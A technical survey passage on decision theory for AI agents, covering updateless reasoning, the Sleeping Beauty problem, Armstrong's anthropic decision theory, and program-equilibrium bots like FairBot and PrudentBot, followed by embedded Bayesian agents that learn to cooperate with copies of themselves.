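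The case for paying also depends on what else the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and asks nothing of anyone. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega and not Omega is *p*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that has met Omega still has to consider *p*, because No-mega's payment depends on what the agent does now.

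An updateless agent can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a version in which the coin may be biased and Omega shows you some practice tosses first. If the final toss goes one way, Omega asks you for $10. If it goes the other way, Omega gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid. If Omega's prediction concerns only what you would do after seeing the same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what the tosses show. The agent uses evidence as an ordinary reasoner would, unless its choice in one branch affects what happens in another.

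### Counting copies only once

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" hold that she should give tails a probability of 1/2, as she did on Sunday. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

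Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can place a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible over the whole experiment. The largest amount she will risk depends on her probability for tails and on whether she counts only the present bet or the bets at both awakenings:

| Probability of tails | Counts only this bet | Counts every awakening's bet |
|---|---|---|
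| 1/2 | $1 | $2 |
| 2/3 | $2 | $4 |

Judged on Sunday, Beauty's best policy is to risk up to $2. She wins $2 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses her stake once on heads. She can arrive at this policy either by giving extra probability to tails or by counting the winnings from both bets. If she does both, she counts the second awakening twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) points out that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder generally make the same decisions, so you can't tell from someone's bets which theory they hold.

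A Beauty who double-counts can lose money whichever way the coin lands. On Sunday, a bookmaker who also doesn't know the result offers her a bet that wins 65 cents on heads and loses 60 cents on tails. The coin is fair, so she accepts. At each awakening he offers her a bet that wins 25 cents on tails and loses 75 cents on heads, and she accepts because it requires odds of only 3 to 1 on tails. On heads, she wins 65 cents and loses 75. On tails, she loses 60 cents and wins 25 cents twice. Either way she loses 10 cents. An updateless Beauty turns down the bets at the awakenings, since the policy of accepting them loses 12.5 cents on average.

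Double counting can occur even when the number of copies is fixed. Suppose ten copies of an agent each consult a separate gauge about a yes-or-no question. Exactly nine of the gauges are right, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each copy whose gauge shows "yes" can bet on yes, and all the copies care about their combined winnings. Nine copies will bet if the answer is yes, and one if it is no, so the best policy is to risk up to $9 per bet to win $1. An evidential reasoner that first updates to a 90% probability of yes, and then counts how many copies are betting with it, will risk up to $81. It counts the evidence twice, because the number of copies betting under each answer already reflects the gauges' accuracy.

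*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends evidential reasoners who update on their own existence, and links the complaints about double counting and sure losses to a perspective it calls "pragmatism". One can hold that the odds Beauty accepts don't have to match her probability that the coin landed tails, but this doesn't recover the 10 cents she loses.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

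Armstrong sets aside the dispute between halfers and thirders and works out what Beauty should do. He supposes that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on how she values the outcomes for her copies.

If she wants the largest total, a policy of paying *x* pounds is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average outcome per copy, the two purchases on tails count as one, so the policy is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or ½ − *x*, and she should pay no more than £1/2. These prices match the bets of thirders and halfers who count only their own bet, although both calculations give tails a probability of 1/2.

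A selfish Beauty could be in either group. Suppose the experimenters create one or two people in separate rooms, depending on the coin. If Beauty values only the person physically continuous with herself, she will pay up to £2/3. If she also identifies with whichever psychologically identical person would have existed had the coin landed heads, she will pay up to £1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. An updateless agent that cares only about its own money has the same difficulty in the earlier cases, because it needs to know whose money counts as its own in the other branches.

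So far, the copies are identical and know it. Armstrong introduces "linkings" to cover agents that differ. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For example, if two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, so the belief is self-confirming. If they both believe that they will choose differently, both defect, which makes the belief false.

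An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility on that assumption, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Suppose each Beauty wants to raise as much money as possible for a shared cause, and has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon enough to value it at 5 pence more than its face value. They can adopt the linking that they will decide alike at any price below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above that amount, and this turns out to be true, but they can't assume that they will decide alike at every price.

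Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. It gives agents with different procedures an explicit way to link their choices, whereas UDT1.1 leaves such links to the agent's mathematical intuition. But agents that differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. The theory needs an agreed method for dividing them and doesn't supply one, so Armstrong doesn't present it as the ideal theory of rational choice. He also accepts that a causal reasoner has no reason to link its choices in this way, although a common ancestor of the agents would have wanted them all to do so.

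### When an updateless agent keeps its procedure

Unlike a causal reasoner that expects to meet predictors, an updateless agent is supposed to have no motive to rewrite itself, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues prove versions of this claim, though they present their results as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

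In their model, some acts are self-modifications, which fix how the agent will respond to particular observations. Every policy that includes self-modifications has an "effective" version, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, if a policy has a robot rewire itself to turn left at the next corner, in the effective version the robot only pretends to rewire itself and still turns left.

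The result for UDT1.1 assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's value depends only on its effective version. Any self-modifying policy then has the same value as a policy that does the same things without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The assumption is necessary because an environment could otherwise penalize agents that don't modify themselves.

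Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT1.1 agent chooses its responses to every situation in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. They consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that way, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation. They want a proof for agents that don't know what they will decide later, and UDT1 is more promising for this purpose because it takes one situation at a time.

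But UDT1 can get stuck on the red button, and an agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself as UDT1.1. The simpler of the two theorems about UDT1 in the paper's main text rules out such traps by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's acts to be at least as good as its own act in the same situation. Together with fairness, this assumption implies that UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper's own objection is that the agent then trusts itself only because it is assumed to believe that its decisions are good.

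Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure. It makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't trigger further self-modifications.
- Modifying yourself to do *b* later is worth the same as only pretending to, given that you will do *b* anyway.
- The agent is certain that its later act will be whatever UDT1 selects, though it need not know which act that is.
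- The agent is certain that the later act which looks best by itself is also part of the best combination with its present act.
- The agent expects a later choice of the best act to turn out at least as well as the best specific act it could name now.

In the proof, an agent that modifies itself gets the value of a particular pair of acts, one now and one later, which can't exceed the value of the best pair. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects the value of the best pair if it chooses the best act now and leaves its later self alone. So it gains nothing by modifying itself, even though it can't predict its later act.

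Demski and colleagues regard the limits on self-modification as severe. They also consider the last assumption too strong, because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. We can also learn little from the proofs about agents with limited time to think, whose earliest beliefs about mathematics can be almost arbitrary. Such an agent would do badly if it always followed the policy that looked best given those beliefs. The paper suggests several conditions that might lead to a theorem for such agents, but doesn't prove one.

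## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Applying FDT or UDT requires knowing how one agent's choice bears on another's, but neither theory gives a complete method for working this out. When the agents are programs that can read each other's source code, each can look for the answer in the other's code.

### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The program reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the player gets the resulting payoff, again 5, 3, 1 or 0. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit J. V. Howard with publishing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with treating it more formally in 2004.

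In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld imagines a charity that lets an AI system decide its donations and publishes the system's code. Other charities' systems could then read the code and respond to it. Trading firms, which gain at each other's expense, have more reason to keep their code secret.

An obvious way to reward cooperation is to run the other program and copy its move. This works against programs that ignore their input, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. It fails when both players submit it. Program A has to run B on A's code to find out what B does. But B begins by running A on B's code, which begins by running B again, and so on, so neither program ever makes a move. (The method could work with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs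 that consult it.)

### Matching the text

The oldest way to avoid the regress is to compare the two programs without running either. Howard and Tennenholtz both described a program, now often called CliqueBot, with this rule:

`if other == me: cooperate, else: defect`

If the other player submits CliqueBot, you get 3 by submitting the same text. Any other text makes it defect, which leaves you with at most 1. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium.

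Now suppose one player types an extra space. Both programs still follow the same rule, but each finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect and each player gets 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even changing a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does, can cause this. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

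Looser comparisons are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected.

Text matching can also support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that any payoffs the players could produce by choosing independently are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to punish them. For example, the players could agree on a program that makes one of them always cooperate and the other cooperate 60% of the time. The first player then gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. The first player has no reason to submit anything else, because the other program would respond by defecting.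 Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Löb's theorem

A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, devised FairBot, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a general theory of such programs. FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only truths.

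When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Without the theorem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both seem consistent with their code, because each FairBot searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it.

Write PA ⊢ P for "PA proves P", and □P for the statement, within PA, that a proof of P exists. The theorem is:

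If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that P is true if provable (□P → P), then PA can prove P. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA already believes that every provable statement is true. But PA can't prove this about every statement. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it could also prove that 0 = 1.

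The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". If PA proved L, it would also prove □L and □L → P, and hence P. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □L → □P. If PA also proves □P → P, then it proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L, so it also proves □L, and P follows.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

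Barasz and colleagues prove that two separately written FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
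4. Putting the last two lines together gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. PA can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates itself.

No similar argument shows that they both defect. FairBot defects when there is no proof of cooperation, and PA can't prove that a proof is missing, because if PA were inconsistent it would prove everything. However, the argument for cooperation doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld tells Filan, two programs that each defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect, so the programmer has to make the program look for proof of the desired outcome.

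FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, because the proof depends on what the programs do and not on their exact text. They can also use different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough logic to carry out the proof.

No program can search through infinitely many proofs, so a practical FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that Andrew Critch proved FairBots with such limits still cooperate if the limits are high enough. But checking every proof up to a given length takes exponential time. *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (Cousin_it, 2026) shows that programs can construct the proofs they need directly, which is much faster. A harder problem is that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible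 in practice, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but PA alone can't prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires the assumption that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for the second test, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

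The table shows how each pair behaves, with the payoff to the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate: 3 | Both defect: 1 | Both cooperate: 3 | Both cooperate: 3 |
| PrudentBot | Only CooperateBot cooperates: 5 | Both defect: 1 | Both cooperate: 3 | Both cooperate: 3 |

One commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* finds PrudentBot's test of how the other program plays against DefectBot artificial, arguing that what matters is how that program would respond if PrudentBot itself defected. But Barasz and colleagues prove that, without a third program for comparison, a program of this type that provably cooperates with FairBot will also cooperate with CooperateBot.

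PrudentBot can also fail to cooperate with a program that closely resembles FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that there is a proof that the other program will cooperate. This program cooperates with itself, and no program can exploit it. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the program defects against DefectBot.

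No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues imagine a program, TrollBot, that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against TrollBot than PrudentBot does.

Whether a program should exploit CooperateBot is also debatable. Barasz and colleagues argue that it should, because many things in the world affect us without responding to what we do. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly won't, so one can describe it as a CooperateBot. Nobody would think this obliged you to go out and spread it.

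Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake when the other player may have planned for being exploited. That player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only if you would cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only if you would cooperate with the second, and so on. If you defect only against CooperateBot, you gain 2 points when you meet it, but you lose 3 when you cooperate with the second program and it defects. When your program seems to be facing CooperateBot, the second program may be simulating it.

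### Searching for both proofs at once

*From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, by the LessWrong author transhumanist_atom_understander, objects to the "otherwise defect" rule in FairBot and PrudentBot. These programs defect when they fail to find a proof, so a practical version needs an arbitrary point at which to give up. Both would cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent, since they could then prove anything.

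The alternative program goes through the proofs in PA one by one, looking for a proof of either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect", and acts on whichever it finds first. The designer has to define both statements. In the first attempt, from late November 2026, "I should cooperate" meant "there is a proof that the other program cooperates", and "I should defect" meant "I cooperate". The program could find a proof of the second statement first only if PA was inconsistent, so in practice it either cooperated or ran forever.

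A second post, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (3 December 2026), keeps the same condition for cooperating but changes the condition for defecting to "a proof that you defect comes before any proof that I defect". The new program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot. This addresses the original complaint because the program now defects after finding a proof that it should, and it needs no cut-off.

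However, it runs forever if it finds neither proof, and like FairBot it still cooperates with CooperateBot. The author has not yet found a version that exploits CooperateBot as PrudentBot does. The author has no rationale for the two conditions, which came from a brute-force search using software that decides which statements hold in a logic of proof order. The software timed out on the match between two copies, but the AI model Claude then found a lemma that completed the argument.

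### Simulating the other program, with a small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, modifies the idea of running the other program and copying its move so that the regress ends. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program on its own code and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. But each simulation has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so the probability that the chain is still going after *n* simulations is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If ε is 0.01, each player's program runs 99 simulations on average, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. When the innermost program cooperates, each program further out copies the move of the one it simulated,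 so the two real programs also cooperate.

Oesterheld compares this to Tit for Tat, with the innermost simulation corresponding to the first round. The comparison suggests how to turn strategies for other repeated games into programs for one-shot games.

The small chance of cooperating outright gives opponents something to exploit, but not enough to make defection worthwhile. DefectBot gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1.04 on average when ε is 0.01, which is far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. An opponent could also try cooperating only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *c*, its expected payoff is

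1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*c* − (1 − ε)*c*²

When ε is at most 1/3, this is highest when *c* is 1, so no strategy does better than always cooperating.

The program is easy to write, and it works against opponents whose code is too complicated to prove anything about. But a lower ε means more simulations, and Filan objects that most of this work is repetition. Oesterheld replies that software could recognise the pattern and calculate the result without running the simulations.

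Oesterheld also proves that his simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the simulating program does. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. But PrudentBot defects, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A modified PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of this does cooperate. CliqueBot defects against the simulating program, which also defects except when it happens to cooperate outright.

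With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a branching tree. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.01 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts an average of 1.98 more, and the process has only about a 1% chance of ever ending. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which have lower counts. For example, the sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.004 has a count of two, so it allows at most two layers of simulation.

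Programs that simulate each other can, if they share random numbers, achieve any payoffs that give each player strictly more than they would get if the others punished them. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve all the payoffs that text matching can.

### What causal reasoners can accept

These programs all cooperate because of what they have read, proved or simulated about the other program, without assuming anything about what their own choices control. A causal reasoner can therefore submit one without changing its view of rational choice, since the program it submits causally affects what the other program reads and does. If the other player has submitted FairBot, a causal reasoner can get 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and at most 1 by submitting one that defects. The other theories recommend the same choice, so cooperation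 in program games doesn't favour any of the theories.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire presents the FairBot result as an example of Hofstadter's superrationality, because the programs cooperate by reasoning about each other and need not be clones. But Hofstadter's players had to assume that everyone would reason alike, whereas FairBot must be able to read the other program. Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, partly because their result requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

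Another program, from Critch and two colleagues, does consider its own move. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". Against an exact copy, the two halves of that sentence are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. But the "if" is only logical implication, so the proof doesn't show that the program's move influences the other's. The program can prove the same sentence about CooperateBot, which would cooperate anyway. An implication is also true whenever its first half is false, which can mislead an agent that compares its acts using these implications.

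The theories disagree again about which move to make, as opposed to which program to submit. Suppose two FairBots are about to cooperate. If one somehow defected while its code stayed the same, the other would still have its proof and still cooperate, so the defector's player would get 5. A causal theorist can therefore say that FairBot was the best program to submit, but that defecting would have been the better move. The logical view rejects the second claim, as it does for exact twins, because the other program cooperated on the basis of a proof about what this code outputs.

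## Learning agents that predict themselves and agents like them

FairBot has to read the other program's code. An agent that can't do this must learn about the other player from experience, starting from its existing beliefs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that learn this way and also learn about their own behaviour. Two copies of such an agent can come to cooperate even if nobody tells them they are copies.

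### Beliefs about whole universes

A standard Bayesian agent starts with a weighted list of possible environments. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest act. After an observation, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The agent's own acts never change the weights, because environments assign probabilities only to observations.

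An embedded Bayesian agent gives weights to whole universes instead. Each universe λ combines a policy for the agent with an environment, so the agent updates twice in each round. It first updates on its own act *a*:

w(λ | *h*, *a*) = w(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

Here *h* is the history, w is the weight of a universe, and ρ(*a* | *h*), the agent's self-model, is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the universes gave to the act. The agent then updates in the same way on what it observes. Its model of the environment is the corresponding average for the next observation, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*).

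The first update can link an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. Suppose the two players are equally bold in every universe the agent considers plausible. Once the agent has acted boldly, it will expect the other player to be bold too, even before seeing that player act.

To choose an act, the embedded agent predicts, for each possible act, what it would observe after updating on having performed it. This is the evidential rule, applied one step at a time. The rule requires a prediction for every act, including acts the agent will never perform, so Meulemans and colleagues require ρ to give every finite history a probability above zero. They call this a "grain of uncertainty", and one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it.

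### Playing against a possible copy

Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that the other player runs its policy and will make the same move. It gives the remaining weight to an independent opponent who cooperates half the time. Its expected payoffs are:

| | The other runs my policy | The other is independent |
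|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 |

Cooperating is worth 3*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*), or 1.5 + 1.5*w*, and defecting is worth *w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 − 2*w*. The agent cooperates when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 5/7 for the match probability. The independent opponent also matches the agent's move half the time, so the match probability at *w* = 3/7 is 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7.

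The calculation assumes that the agent's own act does not shift *w*, which is true if the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate whether or not the other player is a copy. But suppose it believes that developers mostly copy cooperative programs, and so expects to cooperate with probability 0.9 if the other player is a copy and 0.5 if not. If *w* starts at 0.5, cooperating raises it to 0.64 and gives an expected payoff of 2.46. Defecting lowers *w* to 0.17 and gives an expected payoff of 2.67, because the agent then thinks it is probably facing an independent opponent. The agent therefore defects, even though its initial *w* was above 3/7.

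### Functional similarity

Meulemans and colleagues measure the functional similarity of a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents, by comparing the weight of the universe λ that combines them with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the one-round example, if the agent thinks its policy is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", the mutual information is 1 bit when *w* is 1 and zero when *w* is 0. At the threshold of 3/7 it is only about 0.14 bits, so on the evidential view cooperation can be worthwhile even when the players share little information.

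However, mutual information doesn't distinguish similarity from opposition. If the agent were certain that the other player always did the opposite, the mutual information would also be 1 bit, but the agent should defect. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures coupling of any kind. S also describes an agent's beliefs, so two agents can disagree about how similar they are, and both can be wrong.

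If S is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a standard one. Otherwise, coupling helps it predict. Meulemans and colleagues prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well, on average under the agent's own prior, as the same beliefs with the links between policy and environment removed. But in a universe where the players are less similar than the agent expects, coupling can make it learn more slowly.

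### A grain of truth

An agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if its hypotheses contain a "grain of truth", meaning that for some constant *C* > 0, ρ gives every finite history at least *C* times its true probability. Giving the true universe any positive weight is enough to meet this condition. Under this condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if other agents are learning and changing their behaviour.

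The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose agent A has not considered the policy that agent B follows. If A adds that policy to its hypotheses, A's beliefs change, and its best policy may change to one that B has not considered. If B then adds A's new policy, B's best policy may change too. To avoid this, the agents need a set of hypotheses that already includes agents who reason with that same set.

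The condition can be checked directly in an example where two copies repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each caring only about the current round. Each gives prior weight α to the other running the same policy as itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the agent's own next move, so its move doesn't change the weights. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it gives more than half the weight to the other being a copy, however it expects an independent opponent to play.

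If α is 0.1, both agents start by defecting. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy would defect in each of the first *k* rounds against a defector. A run of *k* joint defections has probability *m* if the players share a policy and *m*² if their policies are independent, so joint defection alone raises the weight on a copy from α to α / (α + (1 − α)*m*). Suppose that 5% of policies would defect forever against a defector, and that in each round half of the other policies still defecting switch to cooperation. After four rounds, *m* is about 0.109 and the weight on a copy is 0.504, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If α were below about 0.048, they would never become confident enough to cooperate.

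### Reflective oracles

Agents that consider a much wider range of universes need a way to predict each other without an endless regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee it and switch.

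Their solution is the reflective oracle, which takes a number *p* and a program M that may itself consult the oracle. It answers "yes" if M returns 1 with a probability greater than *p* and "no" if the probability is less than *p*. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

Letting the oracle answer some questions at random prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. But if it gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers likewise lead each player to choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that some oracle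 can answer all such questions consistently.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. If its utilities lie between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that works out the results of both acts and returns 1 with probability (1 + u(1) − u(0))/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 on average exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility.

No ordinary program can do what a reflective oracle does, because the oracle must give some answer even about programs that run forever, and no program can always do that and still be right about every program that finishes. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answer. But there is generally no way to compute how close the current estimate is.

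Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct embedded versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The embedded agents' hypotheses include universes that contain these agents, so their beliefs have a grain of truth. The researchers also construct an alternative to the oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' own predictions. The inductor leaves out programs that never finish, to which a reflective oracle can assign arbitrary outputs. But all agents that use the inductor must share the same prior, and none can plan over an infinite future.

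In both constructions, all agents consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and leave open how agents without a shared oracle could achieve even approximate agreement. Exact Bayesian updating is also usually intractable, so real agents would have to manage without it.

### What the agents converge to

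The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that standard Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. In the example, the two copies who care only about the current round would both defect. Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium to describe how embedded agents behave, building on Spohn's dependency equilibria.

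In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best by the evidential rule given its own beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that happens in play. They can still be wrong about what would follow an act that nobody performs.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents know each other's policies and judge actions that those policies rule out using a shared probability distribution over the universes they might be in if one of them acted differently. If the distribution reflects that they are copies, then defection by one indicates a universe in which both defect, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If it keeps everyone else's policy fixed, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The distribution has to come from outside the theory, for instance from genetic kinship or from a designer who trains an agent against itself.

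For agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, Meulemans and colleagues prove three main results:

- In repeated games where everyone sees every move, the agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium with a probability close to 1.
- If they also all start with the same beliefs ρ, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.
- In more general settings, where agents may see different things and must learn what their acts are worth, they reach only an approximate subjective equilibrium that allows for correlated private information.

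Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in general settings, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium given suitable beliefs, so the concept rules out very little. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster, and so never change and never discover its mistake. Coupled beliefs could make this problem worse, because the agent might also treat a change in its own behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Deliberate experiments could correct such beliefs, but an experiment that really is disastrous could destroy the agent.

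### Why simple universes contain similar agents

The size of *w* depends on the agent's prior. Embedded AIXI agents assign a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ to a universe whose shortest description is *K* bits long, so they favour simple hypotheses. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent and 200 to describe the game. A universe with two copies of the agent then takes little more than 1,200 bits to describe, because one description covers both players. A universe that pairs the agent with a particular unrelated program of the same complexity takes about 2,200 bits, so its prior weight is roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller.

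Meulemans and colleagues take this as a reason to give the copy hypothesis a large prior weight. But there could be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ unrelated programs of that length, and together they could have about as much weight as the copy. A preference for simplicity keeps the copy hypothesis's weight from being negligible, but does not by itself raise *w* above 3/7.

They also prove that a simplicity prior couples an agent's policy to its environment, whichever programming language one uses to measure complexity. The functional similarity of a policy and an environment is roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately, and this number has no upper limit across pairs. The proof constructs pairs that share a complicated subroutine. It does not show that typical agents are similar, or that their similarity favours cooperation.

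### Self-reflective AIXI

A few months earlier, Wyeth (2025) had proposed a closely related agent, self-reflective AIXI, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. It too predicts its acts and observations together, using a reflective oracle. It chooses only its present act by the evidential rule and uses its self-model to predict its later acts.

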